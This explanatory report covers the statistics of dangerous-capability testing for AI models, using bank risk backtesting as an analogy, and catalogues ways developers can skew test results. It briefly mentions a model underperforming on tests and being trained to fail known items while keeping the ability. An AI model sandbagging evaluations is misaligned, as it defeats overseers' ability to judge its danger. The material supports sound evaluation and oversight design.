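Clinical researchers often can't check a trial after every patient, so they plan a few interim looks and adjust the cut-offs to account for them. Pocock's 1977 method applies the same strict standard at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 method starts out very strict and ends close to an ordinary test.

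The latter approach suits a small capability test. Suppose evaluators check the results after 20, 40 and 60 items and may pass a model at any check. If they limit the chance of passing a model at the danger level to 1% at each check separately, the highest passing scores are 4, 12 and 20, and such a model passes 1.6% of the time overall. If they lower the first two scores to 3 and 11, the overall rate falls to 0.9%. The final passing score is still 20, as it would be with no early checks, and 45% of models at the warning level pass by item 40.

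Planned looks also give evaluators a sound way to follow up a warn. Suppose they have a second set of 60 items ready and use it only if the first score is between 21 and 24. A total of 45 or less out of 120 is then a pass, 46 is a warn, and 47 or more is a fail. Over both stages, a model at the danger level passes 0.9% of the time and a model at the warning level fails 4.5% of the time. The test takes an average of 72 items for a model at 30% and 64 for one at 50%. Both averages are well below the 92 items that a fixed test with a single cut-off needs, although evaluators have to write 120 items for the two-stage test.

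### Three conclusions instead of two

Wald's test chooses between two levels, and a warn result means only that the items ran out before it could choose. In 1949 Sobel and Wald published a version with a third possible result, that the true value lies between those levels. De Boer's *Sequential Test with Three Possible Decisions for Testing an Unknown Probability* adapted it to success rates in 1953.

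The evaluators run two of Wald's tests on the same items. One distinguishes a low rate from a middle or high one, and the other distinguishes a low or middle rate from a high one. Once both tests have finished, their combined results classify the rate as low, middle or high. In one of de Boer's examples, the first test separates 20% from 40% and the second separates 60% from 80%, with an overall error rate of 5%. A fixed test would need 55 observations. The sequential version needed fewer on average, except when the true rate was near 25% or 75%, which lie in the gaps between the rates being separated. Capping it at 25 observations raised the error rate to 15%.

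Other designs do about equally well. Simons simulated an alternative 10,000 times in *A Sequential Three Hypothesis Test for Determining the Mean*. In the hardest case, it needed an average of 22.2 observations, compared with 23.7 for a modified version of Sobel and Wald's test.

In a capability test, a warn can mean either that the model solves about 40% of such tasks, which is a reason to prepare safeguards, or that the test was too short, which is a reason to add items. A separate middle conclusion would distinguish the two, but it requires many more items. To fit a middle zone between 30% and 50%, one of the two tests might have to separate 30% from 38%. With the same error limits, that takes about 300 items on average for a model at 30%, compared with 51 for the original test. Evaluators with only 60 items have to accept the ambiguity.

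### Evidence as a bettor's winnings

E-values extend Wald's idea to tests that evaluators haven't fully planned. Suppose a bettor who believes the model is harmless starts with $1. Before each item, the bettor stakes 40% of their current money, at even odds, that the model will get it wrong. Each wrong answer multiplies the money by 1.4, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.6. After five wrong answers and one right answer, the bettor has $3.23.

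If the model's true success rate is 50%, the two outcomes are equally likely and the bettor breaks even on average. If the rate is higher, the bettor loses on average. The money therefore averages at most 1 if the model is dangerous, which makes it an e-value against that hypothesis. A large sum is evidence that the hypothesis is false.

The bound that makes this useful is Ville's inequality. If *E*<sub>*t*</sub> is the bettor's money after *t* items and the hypothesis is true, then

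$$P\left(E_t \ge \tfrac{1}{\alpha} \text{ at any time } t\right) \le \alpha$$

van Meer and Koning (2025), in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*, explain it with fair bets: the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. If it were higher, a bettor could stop on reaching $2 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Likewise, the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%. Evaluators can therefore pass a model whenever the money reaches $100, and a dangerous model will pass at most 1% of the time.

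A second bettor can bet that the model will succeed on each item, at odds that are fair if its success rate is 30%, and the evaluators fail the model if that bettor reaches $20. This is nearly the same as Wald's test, with boundaries of 100 and 20 instead of 95 and 19.8, but here the evaluators can change the stake from item to item based on earlier results, stop if the budget runs out, or return a month later with new items and continue from the same sum.

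Ville's inequality gives a safe boundary, but not necessarily the best one. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) instead derives boundaries from the prior odds and the loss from each type of error. With the earlier losses of 100, 5 and 1 and a 10% prior probability of danger, a pass requires evidence that reduces the odds of danger by a factor of 11. But that boundary only guarantees a missed-danger rate of at most about 9%, far above the 1% limit.

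### Betting against a bank's risk estimates

In 2022, Qiuqi Wang, Ruodu Wang and Johanna Ziegel first circulated e-backtesting, a method that applies e-values to bank supervision. Every day, the supervisor in effect bets that the bank will lose more than it estimated, at odds that are fair if the estimate is accurate.

For a 1% value-at-risk, suppose the supervisor sizes the bets to detect a true exception rate of 3%. Each exception triples the money, and each ordinary day loses about 2% of it. Four exceptions in the first ten days turn $1 into $72. If the model is accurate, the chance of $1 ever growing to $20 is at most 5%. The Basel count would be four, which is still in the green zone, and the bank could stay there for the rest of the year. The method also works for expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, where the payout grows with the size of the loss. It can then use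 both the timing and the severity of losses, which the Basel count leaves out.

The size of the bets matters a lot. After 200 days without an exception, $1 shrinks to less than 2 cents, and the same four exceptions would bring it back to only about $1.20. A supervisor can limit these losses by betting less when recent results show no sign of trouble.

### Item order and related items

Stopping early makes the order of the items important. The panel's borderline model is at the danger level overall but solves only 20% of the 20 hardest items. If those items come first, it has a 21% chance of solving no more than two of them, in which case Wald's test would pass it. The evaluators thought this chance was about 1%. They need to shuffle the items before the test.

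Shuffling doesn't help with related items. In the extreme case, a model solves either all or none of the four items in each family. A bettor who backs failure on every item then multiplies the money by 3.84 (1.4 four times over) when the model fails a family, and by 0.13 when it solves one. For a model at the danger level, the average multiplier is 1.99, so the bettor's money roughly doubles on average with each family and the guarantee fails completely. The bettor should bet only once per family.

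### Savings in tests of language models

Several 2026 papers measured how much sequential methods reduce testing. *Knowing When to Stop*, by Pilditch of AISI (2026), reports the largest savings. Its software stops testing when the estimated success rate is precise enough, or when more data no longer adds much precision. With about 200 items run ten times each, it removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials across nine settings, and 59% to 84% for items scored as success or failure. Stopping early changed the score by 0.6 percentage points on average.

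Much of this saving probably comes from the ten runs per item, which add little information. A 60-item test with one run per item has much less to cut. The method also assumes that the items within a group are interchangeable and arrive in random order, but the testing software it works with doesn't shuffle them by default.

Its intervals may also be too narrow for a safety verdict. In a simulation, intervals meant to contain the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch includes a safeguard that delays stopping when the success rate appears to be below 1%. The main experiment didn't use it because the lowest rate there was about 5%, but a separate test did.

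Pilditch justifies early stopping partly by the principle that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on why data collection stopped. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, counters that this principle holds only under specific conditions. One difficulty is that a Bayesian calculation may average the error rate over all dangerous models. If evaluators treat every success rate from 50% to 100% as equally likely for a dangerous model, they can keep the average chance of missing one below 1% and still miss a model at exactly 50%, the hardest to catch, more than 1% of the time.

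Arviv and colleagues used planned looks with Pocock's method on results from 206 models that process both images and text. Stopping once the score was known to within 2.5 points cut testing by 80%. Their method assumes independent items, a fixed maximum number of looks and samples large enough for a bell-curve approximation. The study started with 600 examples, ten times the size of the whole test in the running example.

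Bhardwaj used Wald's test to detect whether a change had made an AI agent worse and reports needing 78% fewer trials than a fixed test. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues at Google ranked models with e-values using 7% to 22% of the full budget (*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, 2026). Their method chooses the prompts that best separate two models and corrects for that choice, assuming that people's judgements are independent once the prompt is known.

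Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used earlier models' results to pick the most informative questions for a new model, and found that choosing at random sometimes worked better. This is reassuring for dangerous capability tests, where a new model may solve items that no earlier model could.

None of these papers measured the saving for a verdict on a dangerous capability, so their figures shouldn't be applied to one. Judging a model near the danger level is a close comparison, and *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, notes that close comparisons may need almost all the items.

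### Warning lines for a series of results

When a developer tests successive versions, the results form a series like the measurements on a factory's control chart. Such a chart has a control limit, typically three standard deviations from the average, and often a warning line at two, according to LIMSWiki's *Control chart*. In 1955, E. S. Page analysed rules that call for action after one point beyond the control limit or several beyond the warning line.

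A warning line helps detect small changes sooner. Suppose a factory watches only for increases and the average rises by 1.5 standard deviations. A single limit at three standard deviations takes 15 points on average to signal the change. If two points in a row above the warning line also count as a signal, it takes about nine. False alarms become slightly more common, rising from one in 740 points to one in 560. *On Properties of Q-Charts for Variables* (Quesenberry, 1993) likewise found that the one-point rule is generally poor at detecting changes, and that four out of five points beyond one standard deviation is a good all-round signal.

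Evaluators could treat two warns in a row as a fail, but a warn on the 60-item test is far more common than a point above a factory's warning line. A model at the warning level gets a warn 20% of the time, so it would get two in a row 4% of the time, even with fresh items. That would roughly double the false-alarm rate of 3.6%. The rule makes sense only with a narrower warn zone or a longer run of warns.

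### Twelve versions a year

Suppose a developer tests a new version every month and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. If all 12 versions are harmless and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{12} = 46\%$$

The developer can reduce this by splitting a total error budget of 5% evenly across the 12 tests, which gives each test 0.42%. Alternatively, it can require a confirmatory test on 60 new items after any fail. The fail stands only if the model fails again, and otherwise becomes a warn. The table compares the two methods, with the pass mark at 20 throughout.

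| Rule for a fail | At least one false alarm in 12 versions at 30% | Chance that a version at 50% fails |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or more | 36% | 92% |
| 29 or more (budget spread over 12 tests) | 2.6% | 65% |
| 25 or more on two separate tests | 1.6% | 85% |

The confirmatory test does better in both columns. It also adds little testing, because only 3.6% of harmless versions need the extra items. The developer should hold back the release while the test runs, since most of the dangerous versions will fail again.

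The chance of missing a danger also grows with the number of versions tested. If 12 dangerous versions each have a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 11%. Limiting the total chance to 1% across 12 tests would lower the pass mark from 20 to 17, and the share of models at the warning level that pass would fall from 76% to 45%. The limit only has to cover versions that the developer could release after a pass. With two such versions a year, each can have a 0.5% chance of passing if dangerous, and the pass mark is 19.

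The developer can also accumulate evidence across versions by letting the bettor who bets on successes carry money over from one version to the next. A score of 26 multiplies the money by 6.3, so two versions in a row with that score turn $1 into $40. That is past the $20 boundary, although neither version would fail under the cut-off of 29. If every version is harmless, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, however many versions the developer tests.

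However, a long harmless record makes this bettor slow to notice a change, as in the bank example. A version that scores 18 reduces $1 to less than a cent. If the next version scores 30, the money recovers to only $1.34, which is too little to raise an alarm. Page's cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart solves this by resetting the money to $1 whenever it falls below that. Quesenberry found it among the most sensitive charts. The resets weaken the guarantee, so a boundary of $20 now allows an average of no more than one false alarm in 20 versions.

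### Why an old pass does not carry over

Evidence that an older version was harmless can't count towards a pass for a newer one. Suppose the bettor who backs failures has reached $90 on the old version and carries the money over to the new one. The boundary is $100, so a single failed item is enough for a pass, and a new version at the danger level has a 50% chance of failing the first item. The bets on the old version were fair only if that version was dangerous, and its harmlessness is weak evidence that a successor with more training is harmless.

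A developer can carry evidence of danger forward to a new version, as long as ability doesn't fall from one version to the next. If the new version is at or below the warning level, then so were its predecessors, and all the earlier bets on success were fair. Each new version still needs fresh evidence to pass. The assumption about ability may not hold if the new version is a smaller, cheaper model, and then the developer should restart the tests for both danger and safety.

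Accumulating evidence also requires new items for each version. If the first 60 items happen to suit a family of models, a harmless version may score 26 on them, and its equally harmless successor will probably score about 26 too. The bettor would count the same luck as evidence twice. New items are expensive, so a developer that can't write 60 a month may prefer to reuse old items to track progress between versions and save new ones for versions it intends to release.

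## How the tested party can shift the result

The error rates so far apply only if scores differ from the model's true ability because of chance or honest mistakes. But developers run most of these tests themselves, and a fail costs them money. Banks have long been in the same position, because their own risk estimates determine how much capital they must hold. Researchers can compare those estimates with the banks' later losses.

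### More exceptions when capital was scarce

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, followed 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. Their main sample has 497 quarterly observations of individual banks. An accurate 1% value-at-risk should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and the banks averaged 0.54. The average was 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 afterwards.

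A bank that understates its risk needs less capital today. Its capital requirement rises only later, if losses exceed the estimate too often. Understating risk is most tempting when the bank is short of equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, because raising more is then expensive. Exceptions, the days when losses exceed the estimate, are a good place to look for understatement. A bank may well take more or less risk as its equity falls, but losses should still exceed an honest estimate on only 1% of days.

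Begley and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation fall in equity relative to assets led to 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the average number. A fall from 6% of assets to 3.7% is about that size, which is a large change for one bank. They compared each bank with its own average and removed effects common to all banks in the same quarter. They estimate that a bank in this position understated its value-at-risk by about 20%. The effect was stronger at banks with large trading businesses and after a fall in the bank's share price. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions.

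### What the step in the penalty did

The boundary between the green and yellow zones made a second test possible. The table shows how much extra capital each further exception in a year costs a bank with an average value-at-risk of $30 million.

| Exception | Rise in the multiplier | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.40 | $12 million |
| 6th | 0.10 | $3 million |
| 7th | 0.15 | $4.5 million |
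| 8th | 0.10 | $3 million |
| 9th | 0.10 | $3 million |
| 10th | 0.15 | $4.5 million |
| 11th and later | 0 | 0 |

The fifth exception also brings questions from supervisors that the bank must work to answer. A bank with four exceptions therefore has a strong reason to report its risk cautiously. A bank with five already faces most of these consequences, so it has much less to lose by understating its risk.

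Begley and colleagues sorted banks by their exceptions over the previous three quarters. Those with up to three could expect to end the year in the green zone, and those with four to eight in the yellow. In the next quarter, the first group averaged 0.28 exceptions and the second 2.38. Among banks close to the boundary, with two to seven past exceptions, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48, a nearly fivefold difference. So the banks stayed well below the boundary rather than clustering just under it, and were far less careful after they crossed it.

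Bad models could produce much of this pattern without any gaming, since a bank with six past exceptions probably has a worse model than a bank with two. Begley and colleagues argue that model quality is unlikely to jump at exactly the point where the penalty does. When they tested other boundaries as a check, they found no meaningful effect. The link between low equity and extra exceptions was also stronger above the boundary than below it, though in the full sample this difference narrowly missed conventional statistical significance.

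The financial crisis is a harder problem because it may have both reduced some banks' equity and caused losses their models didn't predict. Begley and colleagues reply that banks update their models often, so the models should have adjusted quickly, and that the result holds when they leave out 2007 or control for each bank's recent exceptions. But O'Brien and Szerszen found that banks' estimates adjusted slowly throughout the crisis, which weakens the first point. And when Begley and colleagues excluded the whole crisis, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero in their preferred method.

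The yellow group also has only 24 of the 445 observations in the boundary test. The study is good evidence that banks' risk reports were least reliable when capital was scarce, but weaker evidence that the banks intended this. The fivefold figure is only suggestive. The unreliability is a problem for test designers whatever the motive.

The multiplier itself did little to discourage understatement. A bank that reports $24 million instead of $30 million cuts its capital requirement from $90 million to $72 million. If losses follow a bell curve, it should then have about eight exceptions a year, which raises the multiplier to 3.75 and the requirement back to $90 million (3.75 × $24 million). The penalty therefore only cancels the saving, and only after the exceptions have built up, which may not happen in a calm year.

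### Fewer exceptions without a better estimate

A bank can also improve its backtest result without changing its risk estimate. Suppose its value-at-risk is $8 million and it loses $10 million on its positions but earns $3 million in fees. If the fees count, the net loss is $7 million and there is no exception.

*The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2010) draws on 714 annual reports from 189 of the world's largest banks, covering 2005 to 2008. Fewer than 6% of the banks reported backtesting with clean data, meaning results without fees or trading during the day. Banks with clean data averaged 6.12 exceptions a year, and 23.5% of these banks fell outside the green zone. Banks that included both fees and trading during the day averaged 2.14 exceptions, and 10.8% fell outside the green zone. Using the average counts, Frésard and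 colleagues calculate that clean data would raise a bank's market-risk requirement by about 17%.

After allowing for differences in size, country, year and the riskiness of the business, banks with clean data still had about 1.7 times as many exceptions as the rest. None of this proves deceit, because US rules at the time required banks to use the contaminated figures.

Contamination doesn't always help the bank, since trading during the day can add losses as well as gains. The Spanish bank La Caixa reported eight exceptions with clean data and three with contaminated data in 2007, then five with clean data and nine with contaminated data in 2008. If it could choose which data to use each year, it could report three exceptions for 2007 and five for 2008. Under the later Basel rule that the higher count decides, it would have eight and nine.

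Choices inside the risk model also affect the result. *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* (Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova) examined 17 large banks from 2002 to 2019. Reported risk was about 10% higher at banks that simulated many random market scenarios instead of, for example, replaying past price moves, and about 50% higher at banks that used more than the required year of market history. Banks with little equity were 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. However, they were also more likely to estimate ten-day risk by scaling up a one-day figure, which by the study's estimates gives a number 13% higher than calculating it directly.

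Outside turbulent periods, the less conservative methods did not produce frequent exceptions, so the backtest had little chance of catching those methods. A bank could choose among several methods without breaking any rule.

The best-known case is JPMorgan's, which the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described in its 2013 report on the bank's "whale trades". In January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, which held a huge portfolio of bets on companies' creditworthiness, exceeded its value-at-risk limit. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model that halved the office's value-at-risk, from $132 million to $66 million. This ended the breach and left room for more trading, although the positions were as risky as before. The bank later found that the model depended on manual data entry and contained calculation errors, and it returned to the old model in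 May. The trades lost about $6.2 billion.

JPMorgan's analysts argued that the old model overstated the risk. They may have been right, since banks' estimates had often been far too cautious in calm markets. But the bank switched models while it was over its limit, and the measured risk halved without a matching change in its positions. A supervisor could see both warning signs without understanding the model. The remedy is to run both models side by side for some months and keep the stricter one in force. If the old model is too cautious, the bank holds more capital than necessary during that time.

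### Weak elicitation

An AI developer with a release date has much the same incentive to shift the result as a bank that is short of equity. The developer can lower its model's score by putting little effort into the test. In the running example, giving the model poor tools, so that it solves 40% of the tasks instead of 50%, raises its chance of passing from 0.7% to 18%.

In October 2024 Anthropic published its first review of how well it had followed its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It admitted that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and that it had completed one set of tests three days late. Anthropic concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk because its models were still far enough from the thresholds. That may well be right, but Anthropic had measured that distance with the same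 evaluations. It did volunteer this information, which a company trying to game its tests would be unlikely to do.

An outsider can suspect weak elicitation when users with ordinary tools get far higher scores soon after release than the developer did. If test transcripts show the model repeatedly failing because it can't open a file or runs out of time, the score reflects the setup. A model may also perform below its ability on a test without the developer intending it.

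The countermeasure is for the developer to write down a minimum effort before testing, specifying the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and whether the model gets extra training on similar tasks. The developer could also be required to show that its setup reproduces the best published score of an older model. Without such requirements, there is no agreed standard for how hard a developer must try. Five attempts per item use about five times as much computing as one, and extra training needs specialists who could be doing other work. Few companies have promised much effort of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the published policies of 12 companies, and seven got 10% or less on accounting for improvements such as better tools and further training. Microsoft did better, committing to retest its models at least every six months to account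 for such improvements.

### An easier proxy

A developer can also choose a proxy that its model is unlikely to fail. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in developers' frameworks, reproduces a threshold from an earlier version of xAI's framework. The company would deploy a system if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2" on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. MASK tests behaviour rather than ability, but the example shows how lenient a numerical threshold can be. xAI also said it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks.

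One sign of an easy proxy is a cut-off with no argument linking it to harm. Another is a developer dropping a test just as its models approach the cut-off, though there can be honest reasons for this, such as models already scoring near the test's maximum.

The developer should run the old and new tests on the same models for at least one round, as with the two risk models at JPMorgan. If the old test gives a warn and the new one a pass, the developer has to explain the difference before relying on the new test. Running both roughly doubles the testing for that round. Outsiders could also approve the choice of test in advance, but none of the 12 companies scored above 25% on letting third parties vet or contribute to their testing methods.

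Even a good proxy loses its value if the developer knows the test items. Leaked answers usually raise a score, but a developer could train the model to fail or refuse those items while leaving the underlying ability largely intact.

Held-out items, which the developer never sees, can reveal this. Suppose a model solves 15 of 60 known items and 27 of 60 held-out items of equal difficulty. A gap that large in either direction would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so it deserves investigation. The evaluators must write twice as many items, though, and a held-out item may not stay secret once it passes through the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues propose secure environments in which the developer can't observe the test, and report a trial by Anthropic and AISI. So far such trials have covered only small systems not in commercial use.

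### An earlier version of the model

Testing an early version of a model saves time because evaluators can work while training continues. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI often ran its safety tests on earlier checkpoints (versions saved before training ended) rather than on the models it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the final models.

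The developer can easily show whether the final version scores differently from the tested one by running the 60 items again on it and publishing both scores. For automated questions this takes days at most, but repeating a trial with human participants could delay a release by months. A reasonable compromise is to repeat all the quick tests, and the slow ones only if the quick tests' results have changed.

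An outsider should look for the exact version and date of the tested model, and for any training after that date. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At the second level, auditors would themselves check that the model they examined is the one the company deploys.

An early version of a model is sometimes better for testing than the final one. For example, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training for several biology scores, which makes a pass harder to get. Testing both versions and using the higher score removes any advantage a developer could gain by choosing one.

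### Running the test until it passes

A developer could also repeat the test with fresh items or slightly different settings and report only the lowest score. For a model that solves 40% of the tasks, three independent attempts raise the chance of at least one pass from 18% to 45%, and five raise it to 63%. For a model at the danger level, five attempts raise the chance from 0.7% to about 3%.

A developer can run an evaluation several times and report only the result it prefers. This is hard to detect from outside because a published score doesn't show how many runs came before it. Something similar has happened on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote on models' answers and developers want high scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4. Before the paper appeared, Meta had defended its use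 of special versions on the leaderboard as ordinary experimentation. A developer that did the same on a dangerous capability test would select for low scores.

If many developers published their scores, outsiders could look for a cluster just below the cut-off, on the passing side. Suppose ten scores are within three items of the cut-off. If each is equally likely to fall on either side, the chance that nine or more pass is about 1%. But collecting ten such scores could take years, and scores may cluster below the cut-off for reasons other than manipulation.

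Registering the test plan in advance works better. The developer deposits the plan with an outside body. The plan states the model version, the items, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the cut-offs. The items can stay secret because the developer publishes only a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single question. After the test, an auditor can recalculate the hash and confirm that the test was the planned one.

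Registering a plan takes almost no effort, but it leaves less freedom to fix a test that turns out to be broken, so the plan needs a procedure for dated amendments. Registration also doesn't stop a company from doing a private trial run first. To address that, the testing software has to record every run on a server that the developer doesn't control, which means giving outsiders access to some confidential information.

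### Moving the threshold

Developers have often changed their thresholds and related commitments, which is easier to document because the companies publish the old and new versions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and *Silent Revision* compare several of these changes.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AI research | AI progress well above 2020–2024 rates, for example twice as fast | Progress well above "historical rates" |
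| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Two levels with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| xAI, outside testing | Commitment to external tests of safeguards | May give vetted teams unredacted documents |
| Anthropic, re-testing | Full assessment after six months of better elicitation | No matching sentence |
| Anthropic, pausing | Would pause even if competitors did not | Commitment removed, with published reasons |

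One of Google DeepMind's changes means that a capability test alone can no longer show that a model has crossed its threshold for AI research. The earlier threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development. The later one applies only if the model "has been used" in that way, and a capability test measures what a model can do. The developer would learn afterwards that a model had crossed the threshold, from the actual pace of research.

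The cyberattack change came in September 2025, after Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The timing doesn't prove that the result caused the change. The company said the new version sharpened its definitions to pick out the most serious threats. The assessment of the 12 companies found no clear justification for weaker wording such as this, but notes that a company may simplify its public documents without changing its internal practice.

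Anthropic made a similar change in October 2024. Its first policy had required stronger safeguards for a model that passed at least half of a set of tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. The new policy turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that led to more testing and faster work on safeguards. Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the rule without explaining why. Anthropic said it had learned from the first year that the policy needed to be more flexible. No model had crossed the old threshold, so the change did not let a failed model pass.

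A threshold that depends on competitors can also move while its wording stays the same. Google DeepMind's later framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models, and Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat. If one company releases a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own adds little risk. The Frontier Model Forum has replied that fixed thresholds would put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a real problem for the company, but a rival's release doesn't make the next model any less capable.

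### Telling gaming from honest revision

Thresholds sometimes have to change. Anthropic's threshold for speeding up training became outdated as models improved. Bank supervisors had good reason to loosen the attribution test in 2019, and they did so for all banks at once after a public consultation.

It helps to ask whether the developer would have changed the threshold if its latest model had scored differently. A reason the developer recorded before the test is much more convincing than one it found afterwards. The developer can also apply the new threshold to its older models and publish any verdicts that change. If the only verdict that changes is the one for the model awaiting release, outsiders have good grounds for suspicion.

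A revision can't be judged only by whether it loosens or tightens the rule. *Silent Revision* lists another case, in which a promise not to release a high-risk model became permission to release it once validated safeguards had reduced the risk. The new rule is looser, but it makes sense if the safeguards work, and it doesn't change how the capability is measured.

Publishing the reasons for a change helps outsiders judge it, but doesn't make it safe. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and explained its reasoning at length. Readers could see and dispute the change, but they could no longer rely on the old commitment.

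The simplest protection is to apply a new threshold only from the next model onwards and judge any model already in testing by the old one. If the old threshold was bad, one harmless model may be delayed longer than it should be. An outside body could grant exceptions, provided the developer has no say in who sits on it.

California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to publicly justify any material change. It also allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework. The fine gives developers some reason to keep their commitments, but also a reason to make them vaguer, because it is hard to penalize a developer for not doing something it said it "may" do. Regulators can reduce this incentive by setting minimum contents for a framework.

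### What outside testers can catch

Outside testers can help against all of these moves, but how much they can find depends on their access. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of audit levels. A first-level audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on what the company says. It would miss deliberate concealment and abilities that only sophisticated elicitation brings out. A second-level audit lasts months and can detect a company that reports only its favourable results, but it could still miss undisclosed training runs and long-running concealment.

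Brundage and colleagues very loosely estimate that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. Higher-level audits, which would catch most deliberate deception, are not yet feasible and could cost several million dollars a year. Even a second-level audit may cost as much as California's largest fine for a single violation.

Payment can also bias auditors, because a developer that pays for the audit can choose the firm most likely to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts that prevent this, waiting periods before people move between auditing firms and developers, and payment from sources other than the developer. Auditors also need to be free to publish, but none of the 12 companies has committed to letting outside testers report without interference. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should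 assume the worst about what they couldn't see, as financial auditors may do.

When an outside team reports a lower score than the developer, the higher score should decide the result, as it should when a model is tested with two sets of tools. Outside teams usually have less time and know the model less well, so their elicitation may well be worse.

### Penalties without large steps

Another countermeasure, suggested by the Basel table, is to make the penalty less abrupt. In the 60-item test, a developer can release a model that scores 20 but has to wait if it scores 21. A developer with a 21 therefore has a strong incentive to argue that one of the successes shouldn't count.

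Evaluators could increase the amount of outside checking gradually as scores rise, for example from 15 to 25, instead of requiring it all at a single threshold. A single item would then matter less, and models scoring just below the line would still get some checking. But more than 80% of models at the warning level score 15 or more, so most harmless models would need some checking too. The developer would also still have to make a yes-or-no decision about releasing the model.

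Deterring test tampering requires a different kind of penalty. If a developer gains $10 million by avoiding a delay and has a 10% chance of getting caught, a fine has to exceed $100 million to make tampering unprofitable. A $1 million fine would be too small even if detection were certain. The bank multiplier was also too small a penalty, because it only took back what a bank had saved.

Heavy fines that also punish honest mistakes can discourage developers from reporting them. The economists Kaplow and Shavell, whose work Begley and colleagues draw on, showed that it can be better to offer offenders a smaller but certain penalty if they report themselves. For capability tests, a developer that finds and reports its own weak elicitation could get a warn and an order to repeat the test, while one that hides it would face the full fine. Such a rule should encourage reports like Anthropic's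 2024 review. Some developers will test carelessly at first and confess later, so the leniency should end once the developer has released the model.

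## Turning scores into a verdict and a response

Developers usually run several tests for the same danger, and the results often conflict. They need a rule for combining the results into one verdict and a plan, made beforehand, for how to respond to each verdict.

### Counting alarms

Suppose a developer has eight tests of one danger. Each raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless models and detects 90% of dangerous ones, and the tests err independently. If one alarm is enough for a fail, the share of harmless models that fail is

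$$1 - 0.95^8 = 34\%$$

If a fail requires all eight alarms, the share of dangerous models that fail is only

$$0.9^8 = 43\%$$

The developer can also choose a number in between:

| Alarms needed for a fail | Harmless models that fail | Dangerous models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 5.7% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 0.04% | over 99.9% |
| 6 | under 0.01% | 96% |
| 8 | under 0.01% | 43% |

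Requiring two alarms out of eight would be nearly ideal if the tests erred independently, but real tests often share tools, graders and a computing budget, so their errors are correlated. If there is a 5% chance that poor tools ruin all eight tests at once, no counting rule can catch much more than 95% of dangerous models.

The table also assumes that every test can detect the danger. If the eight tests cover eight different ways of doing harm, a model may be dangerous in only one of them. The two-alarm rule then catches that model 28% of the time, because it also needs a false alarm from one of the other tests. The one-alarm rule catches it 93% of the time.

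When tests cover alternative routes to harm, one alarm therefore has to be enough, and the developer should control false alarms by raising the score that counts as a fail on each test. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, each test's rate can be at most 0.64%. On a 60-item test, this raises the lowest failing score from 25 to 28. A model at the danger level on one route then fails that test 74% of the time instead of 92%, but it gets a warn in nearly all the remaining cases.

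A model must pass all eight tests to pass overall. A model at the warning level on every test, with a true success rate of 30%, would pass overall 11% of the time. A model with a true success rate of 20% on every test would pass overall 96% of the time, so the rule mostly delays models that are already close to the warning level.

### Scoring by bottleneck

When the tests cover successive steps of one attack and the attacker needs all of them, the hardest step matters most. In the invented example below, a criminal group has to complete four steps to break into a bank's network. The table shows its chance of completing each step without AI and with help from each of two models.

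| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80% | 60% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 2.4% |
| Model A | 100% | 90% | 10% | 80% | 70% | 7.2% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 12% |

Model A helps with three steps and has the higher average score. Model B helps with only one step, but it is more dangerous because that step was the bottleneck. Ranking the models by average score or by number of alarms would wrongly rate A as more dangerous.

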